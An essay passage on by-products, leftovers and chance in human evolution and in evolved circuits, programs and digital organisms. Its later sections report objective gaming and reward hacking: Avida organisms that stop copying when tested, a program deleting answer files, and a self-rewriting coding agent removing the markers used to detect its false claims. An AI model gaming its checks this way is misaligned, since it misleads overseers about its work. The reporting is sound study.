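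Chance may still be important in evolution. People choose these examples because they are easy to see, whereas the defects that drift can spread through a whole population are mostly too slight to notice. Chance probably also influenced details, such as which mutations reduced human body hair.

Judgements about whether a trait could have been predicted are also open to doubt, because it is much easier to find a reason for a trait after seeing it. They are most convincing when the same reasoning also predicts other cases. For example, the explanation for the laryngeal nerve's route correctly predicts that the route will change when the artery it loops around develops abnormally.

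| Trait | Most likely class | Evidence for a function | Cost | Chance or history? | Predictable from the ancestor's development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route of the laryngeal nerve | By-product | None for the detour | Slight delay, greater risk of injury | History | Yes |
| Blind spot | By-product | None for the gap itself | Very small | History | Yes |
| Male nipples | By-product | None established | Very small | Shared development of the sexes | Yes, unless later development removes them |
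| Goosebumps | Leftover | Main use lost; possible role in hair growth | Practically none | History | Yes, but not how long they last |
| Appendix | Probably an adaptation, perhaps partly a by-product | Immune tissue and repeated evolution | Appendicitis | Mainly selection and history | Risk of blockage, but not how common it is |
| Wisdom teeth | Adaptation, now often mismatched | Useful for chewing when there is room | Pain, decay and infection | Change in diet, and history | Yes, given softer food |
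| Chin | Mainly a by-product | Some mechanical support; no proposed purpose has strong support | None known | Selection on other parts of the skull and jaw | Upright front of the jaw, but probably not the full chin |

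## Unselected traits in the human mind

Most people who study the evolution of behaviour agree that the human mind has some traits that selection did not favour, such as the ability to play chess. They disagree about how much of the mind arose this way. This dispute is harder to settle than the one about the chin, because abilities and motives leave no fossils and researchers can't measure them side by side with a chimpanzee's.

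### Gould, Pinker and the large brain

Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, argues that selection enlarged the human brain for a few reasons related to life on the African savanna. A brain with that much computing power can do thousands of other things, so he thinks most of what it does is probably spandrels, or by-products. His examples elsewhere include religion, reading, writing, fine art, commerce and war. Buss and colleagues quote him as calling such by-products "a mountain to the adaptive molehill".

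The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in October 1997 with Gould's reply. Pinker started from a premise Gould accepted, that selection is the only known process that can build complicated structures that work well. The brain solves very hard engineering problems when it perceives depth, recognises faces and guides a hand to a branch, so Pinker argued that selection should explain much of the brain.

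Pinker also asked who or what puts a spandrel to use. Most snails have an empty space around the axis of the shell, and a few species brood their eggs in it. They do so because selection changed their bodies to take advantage of the space, not because they are cleverer than other snails. Humans can find uses for a spandrel within a lifetime, as when they rest glasses on their noses, but only because they are intelligent, and a theory of brain evolution has to explain that intelligence. Pinker also thought Gould had the relation between brain size and thinking backwards. A large brain uses a lot of food and makes childbirth dangerous, so selection is unlikely to have favoured size for its own sake. It favoured better thinking, and larger brains were a by-product.

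Gould answered that a structure can be complex without being adaptive in every part. He also applied his distinction between origin and later use to the snail's shell, where the space is a by-product of coiling a tube, even though a few species now use it. His human example was the knowledge of death. Consciousness presumably evolved for other reasons, and conscious creatures then realized that they would die. If Freud was right that fear of death inspired religion, this by-product led to one of the main human institutions.

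Pinker and Gould agreed more than their tone suggests. Pinker wrote that, on the most popular view among evolutionary psychologists, art, music, religion, science and dreams are all spandrels. I think much of their remaining disagreement comes from counting different things. Gould's claim that by-products vastly outnumber adaptations is plausible for activities, since there is no limit to what people can do with a brain or a hand. The mechanisms behind those activities may be mostly adaptations, and Pinker's point about circularity seems right for them.

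Researchers disagree about how many specialised mechanisms the mind has. Cosmides and Tooby proposed hundreds or thousands, each evolved for one problem of hunter-gatherer life. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) argues in reply that neuroscience has found only an intermediate degree of specialisation, and that the brain depends more on its surroundings than researchers used to think. Some specialisation may arise without selection. Gabora and Kaufman (2010), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Creativity*, point out that neighbouring neurons respond to similar features of the world. As a brain grows and responds to more features, distant regions will end up handling different material. This could explain a rough division of labour, but hardly a circuit that computes depth from the images in two eyes.

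### What would count as evidence

Special design is the main evidence for an adaptation. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, count specialisation and presence in every member of a species among its signs, but no single sign is enough. For example, every human has a belly button, but it is only the scar of the umbilical cord, not an adaptation.

When people, rather than selection, put a trait to a new use, Buss and colleagues want anyone making a by-product claim to identify both the adaptation that carries the trait and the motives behind the new use. A full explanation of tennis, for instance, would include a hand that evolved to grip and perhaps a liking for company and status.

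A stricter rule would accept a by-product only after researchers have tested and rejected the adaptive explanations. *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* defends this rule against 31 commentators, some of whom questioned whether evidence of design is necessary or sufficient to identify an adaptation. The rule seems too strict to me because there is always another adaptive explanation to reject, so adaptation becomes the default. It is fairer to compare the hypotheses by how well they predict the evidence. Buss and colleagues give the example of the female orgasm. If it evolved to help transport sperm, women who have orgasms should be more likely to conceive, and in 1998 the evidence for this was weak. If it is a by-product of the development women share with men, just as male nipples are a by-product of the development men share with women, it need not affect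 conception.

A trait that uses as much energy as the human brain can't have spread by drift, so either its own benefits outweighed that burden or it came with another trait whose benefits did. High energy use is therefore evidence against chance, but it doesn't show whether a trait is an adaptation or a by-product.

Buss and colleagues also list 30 findings about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, and say they could not find one that came from thinking about spandrels. This is a reasonable argument about where to look for new findings, but a poor guide to how many traits are by-products, since people who look for adaptations will mostly report adaptations. At least one entry on the list, the claim that human sperm come in several specialised forms, some of which attack rival sperm, has not held up. When Harry Moore and colleagues mixed sperm from different men in 1999, they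 saw no sign of attacks.

### Reading

Reading is the clearest psychological by-product, because selection has had so little opportunity to shape the mind for it. People invented writing a little over 5,000 years ago, or about 200 generations. Selection can spread a single mutation in that time. In a population of 10,000, a variant that started as one copy and gave its carriers a 5% advantage would reach a frequency of about half in 200 generations. But a complicated mechanism needs many such mutations, and for most of those 5,000 years most people could not read, so a variant that improved reading would not have helped them.

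The ability to read is a by-product, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has proposed that learning to read takes over part of the visual system that evolved to recognise objects. In 2010 he and his colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. A patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responded much more strongly to written words in people who could read, including the late learners, than in those who could not.

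The proposal also explains why children who are learning to read often confuse b and d. A cup is the same cup when it faces the other way, so a system for recognising objects should largely ignore the difference between left and right, but readers need that difference to distinguish the two letters. Adults who never learned to read also tend to be poor at telling mirror images apart. The by-product hypothesis here meets the standard that Buss and colleagues set, since it identifies the adaptation, explains the link and accounts for a specific defect.

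Reading is a useful control for harder cases such as music and religion. It is efficient and complex, and it has its own patch of brain in nearly the same place in everyone who reads. Some people have great trouble with it although their other abilities are normal, and this trouble, dyslexia, is substantially heritable. Each of these facts might look like evidence of adaptation if nobody knew that writing began too recently for selection to have produced reading. No similar fact about music or religion is therefore enough to show that selection favoured it.

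### Music

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), Pinker compared music to cheesecake, which people invented because it strongly stimulates tastes that evolved for other foods. On this view, music stimulates abilities that evolved for understanding speech, picking out sounds in a noisy place and reading emotion in a voice. People make music because they enjoy it, and it need not have helped anyone reproduce.

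Darwin suggested that music evolved to attract mates. Miriam Mosing and colleagues tested this in 2015 on more than 10,000 Swedish twins and found little support, although mating in modern Sweden may be a poor guide to mating in the distant past. Two other adaptive explanations appeared together in 2021. Patrick Savage and colleagues argued that making music together strengthens social bonds, while Samuel Mehr and colleagues argued that music evolved as a signal that is hard to fake. In their account, a group that sings and dances in close coordination shows outsiders that it can act together, and a parent who sings to a baby shows that the baby has the parent's attention.

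Unlike reading, music seems to exist in every society that anthropologists have described well, and children take to it without lessons. Bone flutes from Germany are around 40,000 years old, and singing could be far older. Music is therefore old enough for selection to have shaped it, but a by-product of hearing and speech would also be old and universal. Some brain regions respond more to music than to other sounds, and some people are born unable to follow a tune, but the case of reading shows that such findings are weak evidence of selection.

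A better test would look for a feature that only one account predicts. Lullabies are the most promising case. Listeners can often recognise a lullaby from an unfamiliar culture, and in a 2021 experiment babies relaxed more to foreign lullabies than to other foreign songs. Both findings fit Mehr's account, but they also fit a simpler one, in which selection favoured a soft, slow, soothing voice and people later built songs on it. I'd guess that some ingredients of music are adaptations and that symphonies are not, but it is still unclear whether selection ever favoured anything specifically musical.

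### Religious belief

The usual by-product account starts from two abilities. People are quick to suspect that someone is behind an event, presumably because it was safer to mistake the wind for a prowler than the reverse. They also constantly guess at what others think and want. People with these abilities easily imagine invisible beings with intentions. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer adds that ideas are especially easy to remember and pass on if they break just one or two ordinary expectations, such as the idea of a person who can walk through walls.

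Adaptive accounts of religion mostly concern cooperation. People who believe that a god watches and punishes them may cheat less, and a costly ritual can show that a member is committed to the group. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 nineteenth-century American communes and found that religious communes that demanded more sacrifices tended to last longer, but they found no such link in secular communes. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues (2016) had 591 people in eight societies divide coins between a distant stranger of the same faith and either themselves or a neighbour. Those who thought their god knew more and punished more gave the strangers a larger share.

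Both results suggest that religion can help people cooperate, but neither shows that genes for religious belief spread for that reason. Communities also pass on their customs by teaching, so a faith that helps its members cooperate can outlast its rivals without any genetic change. Even if human minds merely found gods easy to imagine, this cultural selection could have spread belief in gods who care about honesty.

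According to Buss and colleagues, a claim that religion is an exaptation would have to specify the original traits, the process that gave them a new use, and how that use helped survival or reproduction. The by-product accounts do well on the original traits, but less well when researchers directly test the link between those traits and belief. Will Gervais and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,417 Americans and found that the best predictor of belief was whether people had grown up among adults who visibly acted on their faith. Skill at inferring other people's mental states was a much weaker predictor. The survey explains why some people believe and others don't, but it doesn't explain why almost all humans are capable of belief. An ability that everyone has could be necessary for belief and still not explain differences between people.

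### Heritable mental disorder

Schizophrenia affects a little under 1% of people, and twin studies put its heritability at around 80%. Robert Power and colleagues (2013) used records for 2.3 million Swedes and found that men with schizophrenia had about a quarter as many children as other men, and women about half as many as other women. Selection should therefore remove genes that raise the risk of schizophrenia.

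Keller and Miller (2006), in *Resolving the paradox of common, harmful, heritable mental disorders*, compared three explanations of why it has not:

- The variants may have been harmless to human ancestors. But this requires the disorders to have cost almost nothing in the past, which is hard to believe given how disabling they are.
- The variants may have benefits that balance the harm. Keller and Miller replied that selection would then have made some of them common, and that geneticists should already have found them.
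- New mutations may keep arising as fast as selection removes the old ones, which is the mutation–selection balance described earlier.

Keller and Miller favoured mutation–selection balance. Many genes affect the brain, and their effects combine, so damage to any of many genes can disturb the same complex behaviour. Each harmful variant can therefore be rare while the disorder is fairly common. They also noted that inbreeding, brain injury and having an older father all raise the risk of mental disorder. Inbreeding exposes harmful variants that one good copy would otherwise mask, and older fathers pass on more new mutations.

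Among the commentators, Mayo and Leach (2006), in *Are common, harmful, heritable mental disorders common*, accepted the conclusion but doubted that there was a paradox, since it isn't clear that mental disorders are unusually common compared with other heritable diseases. Klimkeit and Bradshaw (2006), in *Heritable mental disorders*, thought that Keller and Miller had dismissed benefits too quickly, and that the relatives of affected people might gain. The Swedish records suggest that any such gain is small. Sisters of people with schizophrenia had 2 or 3% more children than average, but brothers had slightly fewer, far from enough to offset the loss among affected people.

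Genome studies have since found both rare and common variants that affect the risk of schizophrenia. In 2022 Tarjinder Singh and colleagues compared the protein-coding DNA of about 24,000 people with the disorder and 97,000 without. They identified ten genes in which very rare damaging mutations raise the odds of schizophrenia 3- to 50-fold. Keller and Miller had expected rare harmful mutations like these. But in the same year Vassily Trubetskoy and colleagues, in a study that included about 77,000 patients, found 287 regions of the genome where common variants each affect the risk slightly. Together, common variants account for about a quarter of the variation in liability to schizophrenia. Keller and Miller had expected most of the variants to be rare, so they were at least partly wrong.

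A harmful variant can become common without a hidden benefit, though. Suppose a variant raises the risk of the disorder from 1% to 1.05%. That is 5 extra cases among 10,000 carriers, and if people with the disorder have about 65% fewer children, carriers have about 0.03% fewer on average. Selection this weak takes thousands of generations to remove a variant, and in the meantime chance can make it common. A rare mutation that multiplies the odds by 10 reduces its carriers' average number of children by about 5%, and selection usually removes it within a few dozen generations. On this arithmetic, both common and rare variants can be harmful without a hidden benefit, with effects of different sizes. This fits the pattern Koch and Sunyaev describe for other traits, in which variants with larger effects tend to be rarer.

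The evidence from older fathers has weakened. Jacob Gratten and colleagues (2016) calculated that new mutations explain only a small part of the extra risk to these fathers' children, and suggested that men who carry more risk variants tend to have children later. Mutation–selection balance still seems the best general explanation of why these disorders persist, with drift accounting for the common variants.

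### Autism as a possible side effect of selection

A different explanation is that selection changed the human brain in a way that helped most people but left everyone closer to a disorder. *A General Principle of Neuronal Evolution Reveals a Human-Accelerated Neuron Type* (Starr and Fraser, 2025) argues that this happened with autism, using measurements of gene activity in more than a million neurons from six species.

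They first found that common types of neuron evolve more slowly than rare types, presumably because a harmful change in a common type does more damage. This pattern is clear on the chimpanzee branch of the family tree but hardly holds on the human branch. The main exception is the most common type of neuron in the cortex, which changed much faster in humans than expected for such a common type. These neurons connect cortical areas with one another, and other studies have linked them to autism.

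In these neurons, genes strongly linked to autism tend to be less active in humans than in chimpanzees. This bias was stronger than in any of 359 other sets of genes linked to human traits. Diet or age could affect such a comparison, so Starr and Fraser turned to existing data on clumps of brain tissue grown from fused human and chimpanzee cells. Each fused cell contains both genomes, so the human and chimpanzee copies of a gene share the same surroundings. If drift alone had changed the genes' activity, the human copy should be less active about half the time. The human copy was less active in 27 of the 32 autism-linked genes whose activity had changed on the human branch. Genes whose activity had changed on the chimpanzee branch split about evenly.

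The proposed explanation is that autism becomes likely when the activity of certain genes falls below a threshold. For most of these genes, losing about half of the normal activity makes autism more likely. One of them, *DLG4*, is 2.5 times as active in chimpanzees as in humans. If its activity is 100 in a chimpanzee and 40 in a human, losing one of the gene's two copies would reduce it to 50 in the chimpanzee and 20 in the human. If the threshold were about 30, the same mutation would make autism likely only in the human.

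The evidence that drift was not responsible is good. It is harder to show that selection favoured the lower activity rather than merely ceasing to prevent it. Starr and Fraser argue against relaxed selection because the activity of these genes varies little between people, but they can't rule it out at some point in the past. They also can't show directly that autism is more common in humans, since comparing social behaviour across species is difficult and researchers have seen autism-like behaviour in other primates. And by the standard of Buss and colleagues the account is incomplete, because nobody has shown what benefit the lower activity brought. (Autistic people have fewer children on average, so autism is unwanted by the standard of fitness. Whether it is bad for the person is a separate question, and many autistic people say it isn't.)

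This explanation is compatible with mutation–selection balance. Selection may have moved the whole species towards the threshold, while rare mutations, many common variants and the environment determine who crosses it.

### Differences between people and traits that everyone shares

The argument from evolved minds is about what a selection process does to minds in general, so its first step needs unselected traits that all humans share. Most of the evidence for harmful chance effects, however, concerns differences between people. Shared traits and differences are easy to confuse because heritability measures only differences. Having five fingers on each hand depends heavily on genes, but the heritability of finger number is close to zero because nearly everyone has the same genes for it and the exceptions are mostly due to accidents.

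Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1990 that complicated mental machinery has to be nearly the same in everyone. Such machinery depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles the genes of two parents in every child. If people differed in the essential parts, most children would inherit genes that didn't work together. Heritable differences should therefore consist mostly of small variations and damage, which is what the studies of schizophrenia show. The damage differs from person to person, so it doesn't give people a common motive.

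A motive that everyone shares could have spread by chance only if it barely reduced fitness. The drift barrier for a population of 10,000 is a fitness loss of about 0.005%. If fitness were simply proportional to the time a person spends usefully, this loss would amount to about three seconds of a waking day. The comparison is crude, and a motive that rarely affected what people did could have no effect on fitness. But a random urge strong enough to take up an hour a day would almost certainly have reduced fitness too much to spread on its own.

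A by-product can persist even if it reduces fitness substantially, as long as the benefits of the adaptation that produces it outweigh the harm. The best candidates for shared human motives that selection did not favour are extensions of motives that it did. Affection for pets, for example, probably comes from the feelings that make people care for infants. Such motives may be useless or even harmful to fitness, but they aren't random. Someone who understood how parents respond to a small creature with large eyes might well have predicted affection for pets.

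I know of no human motive that is universal, seriously harmful to fitness and well explained by chance. This is strong evidence against large motives of that kind, which theory also gives reason to doubt, but little evidence against slight ones. Genome studies compare people who carry a variant with people who don't, so they can't detect a variant that everyone carries. Comparisons with other apes can, but so far they show changes in gene activity, not in what people want. The human mind may well contain many faint biases that have no function and that nobody has noticed.

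The difference between individuals and the species matters less for AI than it does in biology, because a company usually trains one network and then runs many copies of it. A quirk that arose by chance in that training run would be peculiar to that run, but every copy would share the quirk without it first having to spread through a population.

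## What evolutionary search leaves behind in programs, circuits and robots

Researchers can rerun an evolutionary search as often as they like, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution to see whether music or religion would appear again. Researchers can also change the scoring rule and examine the ancestors of whatever evolves. They know exactly what they selected for, which makes it much easier to tell whether selection favoured a trait.

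### One evolutionary algorithm, step by step

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, described the first use of evolutionary search to configure a real reprogrammable chip directly. Software can change what each cell of such a chip does and how the cells connect. Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. His algorithm worked like this:

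1. The program creates 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specifies the functions and connections of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. At this point every setting is an accident, and some of these accidents may survive to the end.
2. It loads each string onto the chip, plays five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scores the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Anything that doesn't affect this difference is free to vary. Anything that stays the same during scoring, such as the chip itself, can cause a mismatch later.
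3. It selects parents. The best string passes to the next generation unchanged, and higher-ranked strings have a better chance of becoming parents of the other 49. Useless settings can hitchhike with useful ones on the same string, and in a population of 50, chance alone can fix a setting quickly.
4. In 70% of cases it recombines two parents, joining the first part of one string to the last part of the other. This separates some hitchhikers from the settings they came with, but it also favours circuits that still work after such a cut.
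5. It mutates each new string, changing 2.7 bits on average. One bit can affect several properties of the circuit, so by-products can enter here. If the mutation rule makes some changes impossible, leftovers can persist.

The program then goes back to step 2. Thompson ran it for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks because each circuit needed about five seconds of testing.

Chance had a large effect early on. The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. The population became genetically similar before its scores began to rise, so many of the settings its members shared must have spread for reasons other than improving the circuit.

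Chance also determined which tone gave the high voltage, because the score measured only the size of the voltage difference between the tones. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, and by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone. From the scoring rule, one could have predicted that the circuit would settle on one arrangement or the other, but not which one.

### Thompson's circuit

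The final circuit appeared to work perfectly. Many people had thought this impossible because the circuit had no clock and each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones have cycles about a hundred thousand times longer. Thompson tested which cells mattered by forcing randomly chosen cells to give a constant output and leaving them that way if the score did not fall. He found that the circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells.

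Some of those 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet disabling one of them severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later tests indicated that they slightly altered the timing of signals passing next to them. The tests did not explain how the circuit measured the length of a cycle.

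These cells made the experiment famous, but selection may have favoured them. If a cell's setting improved the score when it first appeared, it was selected for. The setting could instead have been there by chance, with later mutations adjusting the rest of the circuit around it. Disabling the cell would do damage in either case, so to tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the score rose in the circuit's ancestors when the setting appeared.

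The circuit's sensitivity to temperature is a clearer by-product. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C that the chip experienced during the run, but at 43°C or 23.5°C the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. Without a clock, the circuit had to rely on the natural speed of its components, which changes with temperature. An engineer who knew this could have predicted the problem.

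Thompson also expected the circuit to depend on the particular piece of silicon. When he moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it also performed worse in later tests on a second chip of the same type. But another circuit in the final population already scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that worked on all of them.

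An engineer could therefore have predicted, in general terms, that the circuit would depend on temperature and on the particular chip. It would have been much harder to predict that unconnected cells would play a role, and nobody could have said in advance which cells those would be.

### Junk code in evolved programs

Thompson's strings had a fixed length. In genetic programming the candidates are programs, and recombination swaps pieces of code of different lengths, so a program can grow. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes early experiments in which the programs kept getting longer. This growth, called bloat, eventually made testing them extremely slow. The programs were full of code that researchers could delete without changing what the programs did.

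William Langdon measured program growth in 2000. Over the first 50 generations, program size grew roughly as the number of generations raised to a power between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling the generations made programs about 2.3 to 2.8 times as long. In runs of up to 600 generations, growth on one problem approached the square of the number of generations. On another problem, which allowed only a limited set of scores, growth slowed once the population had converged.

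Swapping code cannot explain this by itself, because it only moves code from one program to another. Longer offspring must survive more often than shorter ones, and researchers have proposed several reasons:

- Junk code may protect offspring. Suppose that a program has 20 working instructions and that 90% of changes to them do damage. If it has no junk, a random change leaves it unharmed 10% of the time. With 80 junk instructions added, the figure is 82%.
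- There may simply be more long programs. For any given score, there are usually far more long programs that achieve it than short ones, so a search among equally good programs tends to find longer ones.
- Removing code may be riskier than adding it. Cutting out a large piece will probably remove something that works, while inserting a large piece into a stretch of junk does no harm. The offspring that survive have therefore gained code on average.

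All of these explanations may be true, but they put bloat in different classes. If junk spreads because it protects offspring, selection favours it, even though the programmer's scoring rule doesn't reward it. If long programs are merely more numerous, bloat is closer to a product of chance. If the cause is the difference between adding and removing code, bloat is a by-product of how programs are recombined. Protection is unlikely to be the whole explanation for continued growth, because more junk adds very little protection to a program that is already 99% junk. In all of these cases, bloat is something the designer didn't want.

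The same protection against harmful mutations could have made Thompson's circuit small. About 42% of offspring would have escaped a harmful mutation if only the bits for 32 cells mattered, compared with about 7% if all 1,800 bits had mattered. Thompson suggested that this effect might explain why the circuit used so few cells.

Selection for unharmed offspring can stop evolution. Lehman and colleagues mention an experiment in which digital organisms evolved their own mutation rate to zero. This helped in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but it prevented further adaptation.

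Bloat surprised the researchers who first saw it. Someone starting a run of genetic programming today can expect it and even estimate how fast the programs will grow, but can't predict what the useless code will consist of.

### Digital organisms

Lenski, who began the long experiment with bacteria, has also studied evolution in a computer system called Avida. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that perform certain logical operations get more processing time, so they copy themselves faster. The hardest of these operations, EQU, checks whether two numbers are equal.

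In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 populations evolved the operation EQU. In another 50 populations, they rewarded EQU but not the simpler operations, and EQU never evolved. Lehman and colleagues add that every solution was different and that they involved from 17 to 43 instructions.

In several populations, the line of descent that led to EQU included harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that harmful would practically never fix on its own, but a second mutation can rescue it before it disappears. An organism with half the normal fitness leaves on average half a descendant in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on, for a total of one descendant over all later generations. The second mutation therefore has to occur almost immediately. Such rescues sometimes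 happen in a population of several thousand organisms over thousands of generations.

After that, the harmful mutation spreads along with the one that rescued it. The combination is an adaptation if EQU needs both, but a harmful mutation that was only in the same lineage is a hitchhiker and remains a defect.

The rewards made it reasonable to expect EQU, and the runs without rewards for simpler operations show how much those rewards mattered. Nobody could have predicted which 23 populations would succeed or which harmful mutations their descendants would carry.

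### By-products with a known cause

A claim that a trait is a by-product is most convincing when researchers can add or remove the cause. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did this for modularity in small neural networks. A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many connections within them and few between them. Each network had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image.

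In 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured fewer and shorter connections (a lower "connection cost") a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the standard measure of modularity was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The networks handled the left and right halves in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost and in none of the runs without one.

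Clune and colleagues also found out why selection for less wiring produces modular networks. Networks that solve the problem perfectly exist at every level of modularity, so selection for correct answers does not favour modular ones. But the networks with the least wiring are nearly all modular, and less wiring goes with more modularity even in random networks. The by-product therefore follows from the selected trait, as it did in the simulated immune cells that always evolved antagonism. It was also predictable, since neuroscientists had already suggested that shorter wiring would make brains modular.

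Modularity also made the networks better at evolving. When the task changed to reporting a pattern on either side, the networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically adapted in 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Clune and colleagues were therefore cautious about calling modularity a spandrel.

In one experiment in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, some populations of digital organisms kept a harmful trait as a by-product of how their genes were arranged. Researchers let the organisms evolve to secrete a molecule that helped their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for making it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it. Some kept them, and did so again when the researchers repeated this stage many times from the same starting population. In these populations, the secretion gene often shared a stretch of code with a vital gene, so most mutations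 that would have stopped the secretion also damaged the vital gene. Someone could have predicted which populations would keep secreting by examining their genomes before the penalty increased, but not from the scoring rule alone.

### A collection of surprises

People often cite the anecdotes in this collection as evidence that evolution produces traits nobody wants. Most of them describe objective gaming or clever solutions, which selection favoured. No more than about half a dozen of the 32 concern traits that it did not favour. The following cases show the difference:

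| System | What the researchers selected for | What evolved | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking creatures | Average speed over ten seconds | Tall bodies that fell over | Objective gaming |
| Automatic repair of a sorting program | Output with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list | Objective gaming |
| Player of the video game Q*bert | Points | Use of a bug that raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million | Objective gaming |
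| Avida, with faster copiers removed after a test | Copying no faster than the parent during the test | Organisms that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs | Objective gaming |
| Simulated swimming creatures | Swimming speed | A tiny, useless fin | Leftover |

The fin began as a large block added at random early in the creature's evolution. The mutation rule could shrink or move body parts but never delete them. When the block began to get in the way, selection reduced it to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it did least harm. Anyone who had read the mutation rule could have expected such remnants.

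In one case, objective gaming weakened selection. A program got a perfect score by deleting the files that contained the correct answers. While the files were missing, the scoring program also gave every other candidate in the population a perfect score, so chance alone decided which candidates left offspring.

The collection can't show how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. If the 50 or so researchers involved had run ten experiments each, 32 surprises would be a rate of about one in 16, but with a thousand each it would be about one in 1,600.

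Whether an outcome is surprising also depends on the observer. Lehman and colleagues warn that an outcome the experimenter had no good reason to expect can look obvious afterwards. They also say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what will evolve, though a new simulation sometimes still surprises them. This suggests that some surprises reflect inexperience with a system rather than a limit on what anyone could predict.

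### Shared problems in AI safety

Joel Lehman, who led the collection, argued in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that evolutionary search has five safety problems in common with other AI methods. The list comes from Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016), who illustrated it with a robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot gets where it is going but knocks over a vase, because the score ignores vases.
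- Reward hacking: the robot earns points for each mess it cleans, so it makes new messes.
- Scalable oversight: a thorough inspection is too expensive to do often. If a person only glances at the room, a robot that hides dirt under a rug scores well.
- Safe exploration: the robot may have to break a vase to learn that it shouldn't. In evolutionary search, a mutated copy of a safe robot may also be unsafe.
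- Distributional shift: the robot meets situations that it never met in training.

Of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", reward hacking is objective gaming, and distributional shift can produce a mismatch. The paper's example of a broken vase is a by-product if the robot knocks the vase over while taking a short route that the score rewards. None of the five problems is specifically about traits that spread by chance.

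Lehman thinks published work gives little evidence of how common side effects are. Simulated robots usually live in a closed space that contains only walls and whatever the task requires, so they have nothing to break. Experimenters who run into reward hacking usually correct the score and publish only the final version. Lehman left open whether evolutionary search raises different safety concerns from gradient descent. Researchers have since begun to compare the two on language models, and have used language models to direct evolutionary search.

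### Programs that language models mutate

In the classic algorithm, mutations are random, but several recent systems ask a language model to propose them. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) used one of these systems, OpenEvolve, to search for error-correcting codes. At each step, the model receives the best program so far, some background knowledge and feedback on the results, and proposes a specific edit. The system divides its programs among four to six separate populations, occasionally moves programs between them, and keeps an archive of different kinds of solution so that the search doesn't settle on one too early.

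Needless code also appears when language models write the programs. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025), which evolves methods for finding formulas that fit data, reports that the models tend to write overly long code and that redundant or non-functional logic accumulates, which it compares to bloat in genetic programming. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein and Kotthoff, 2025) found that code tends to become more complex as the model is prompted repeatedly, and that the extra complexity sometimes makes the code perform worse.

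The resemblance to classic bloat may be superficial. A model that edits deliberately doesn't cut programs at random places, so junk code has much less damage to prevent. A likelier cause is that models asked to improve a program usually add something. If so, the trait comes from biased mutation, and a developer could predict it before the search begins by studying how the model edits programs. Van Stein and Kotthoff found that different models have different coding styles, which fits this explanation.

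*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) tested how repeatable such searches are by giving the model the same prompt that had led to a breakthrough. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new program usually achieved a substantial part of the original improvement in score. Someone who knows the prompt can therefore roughly predict the gain, but not the code or its quirks.

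Some systems apply the same loop to the agent that writes the code. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites the program through which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The language model stays the same. The agent's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers scored agents on whether they avoided claiming to have used tools they had not used. In another case of objective gaming, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

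### Evolution strategies and forgotten abilities

Evolutionary search can also change a language model's parameters directly. In the method called evolution strategies, a program makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the original model:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of parameters, α is the step size, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and Zᵢ is how many standard deviations above or below average that copy scored. The update moves the model towards the noise in the high-scoring copies and away from the noise in the low-scoring ones.

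Two studies have compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that uses gradient descent. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on mathematics and reasoning with both methods. Evolution strategies usually came within about four percentage points of GRPO, although on one arithmetic puzzle the smaller model reached only 15% with evolution strategies and 38% with GRPO. They then trained a model on that puzzle while checking how well it could still choose sensible endings for short passages. Its accuracy on the passages stayed stable with GRPO, but with evolution strategies it fell by about 10% from its best level and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the puzzle. They tested only one earlier ability and used a population of only 30 copies.

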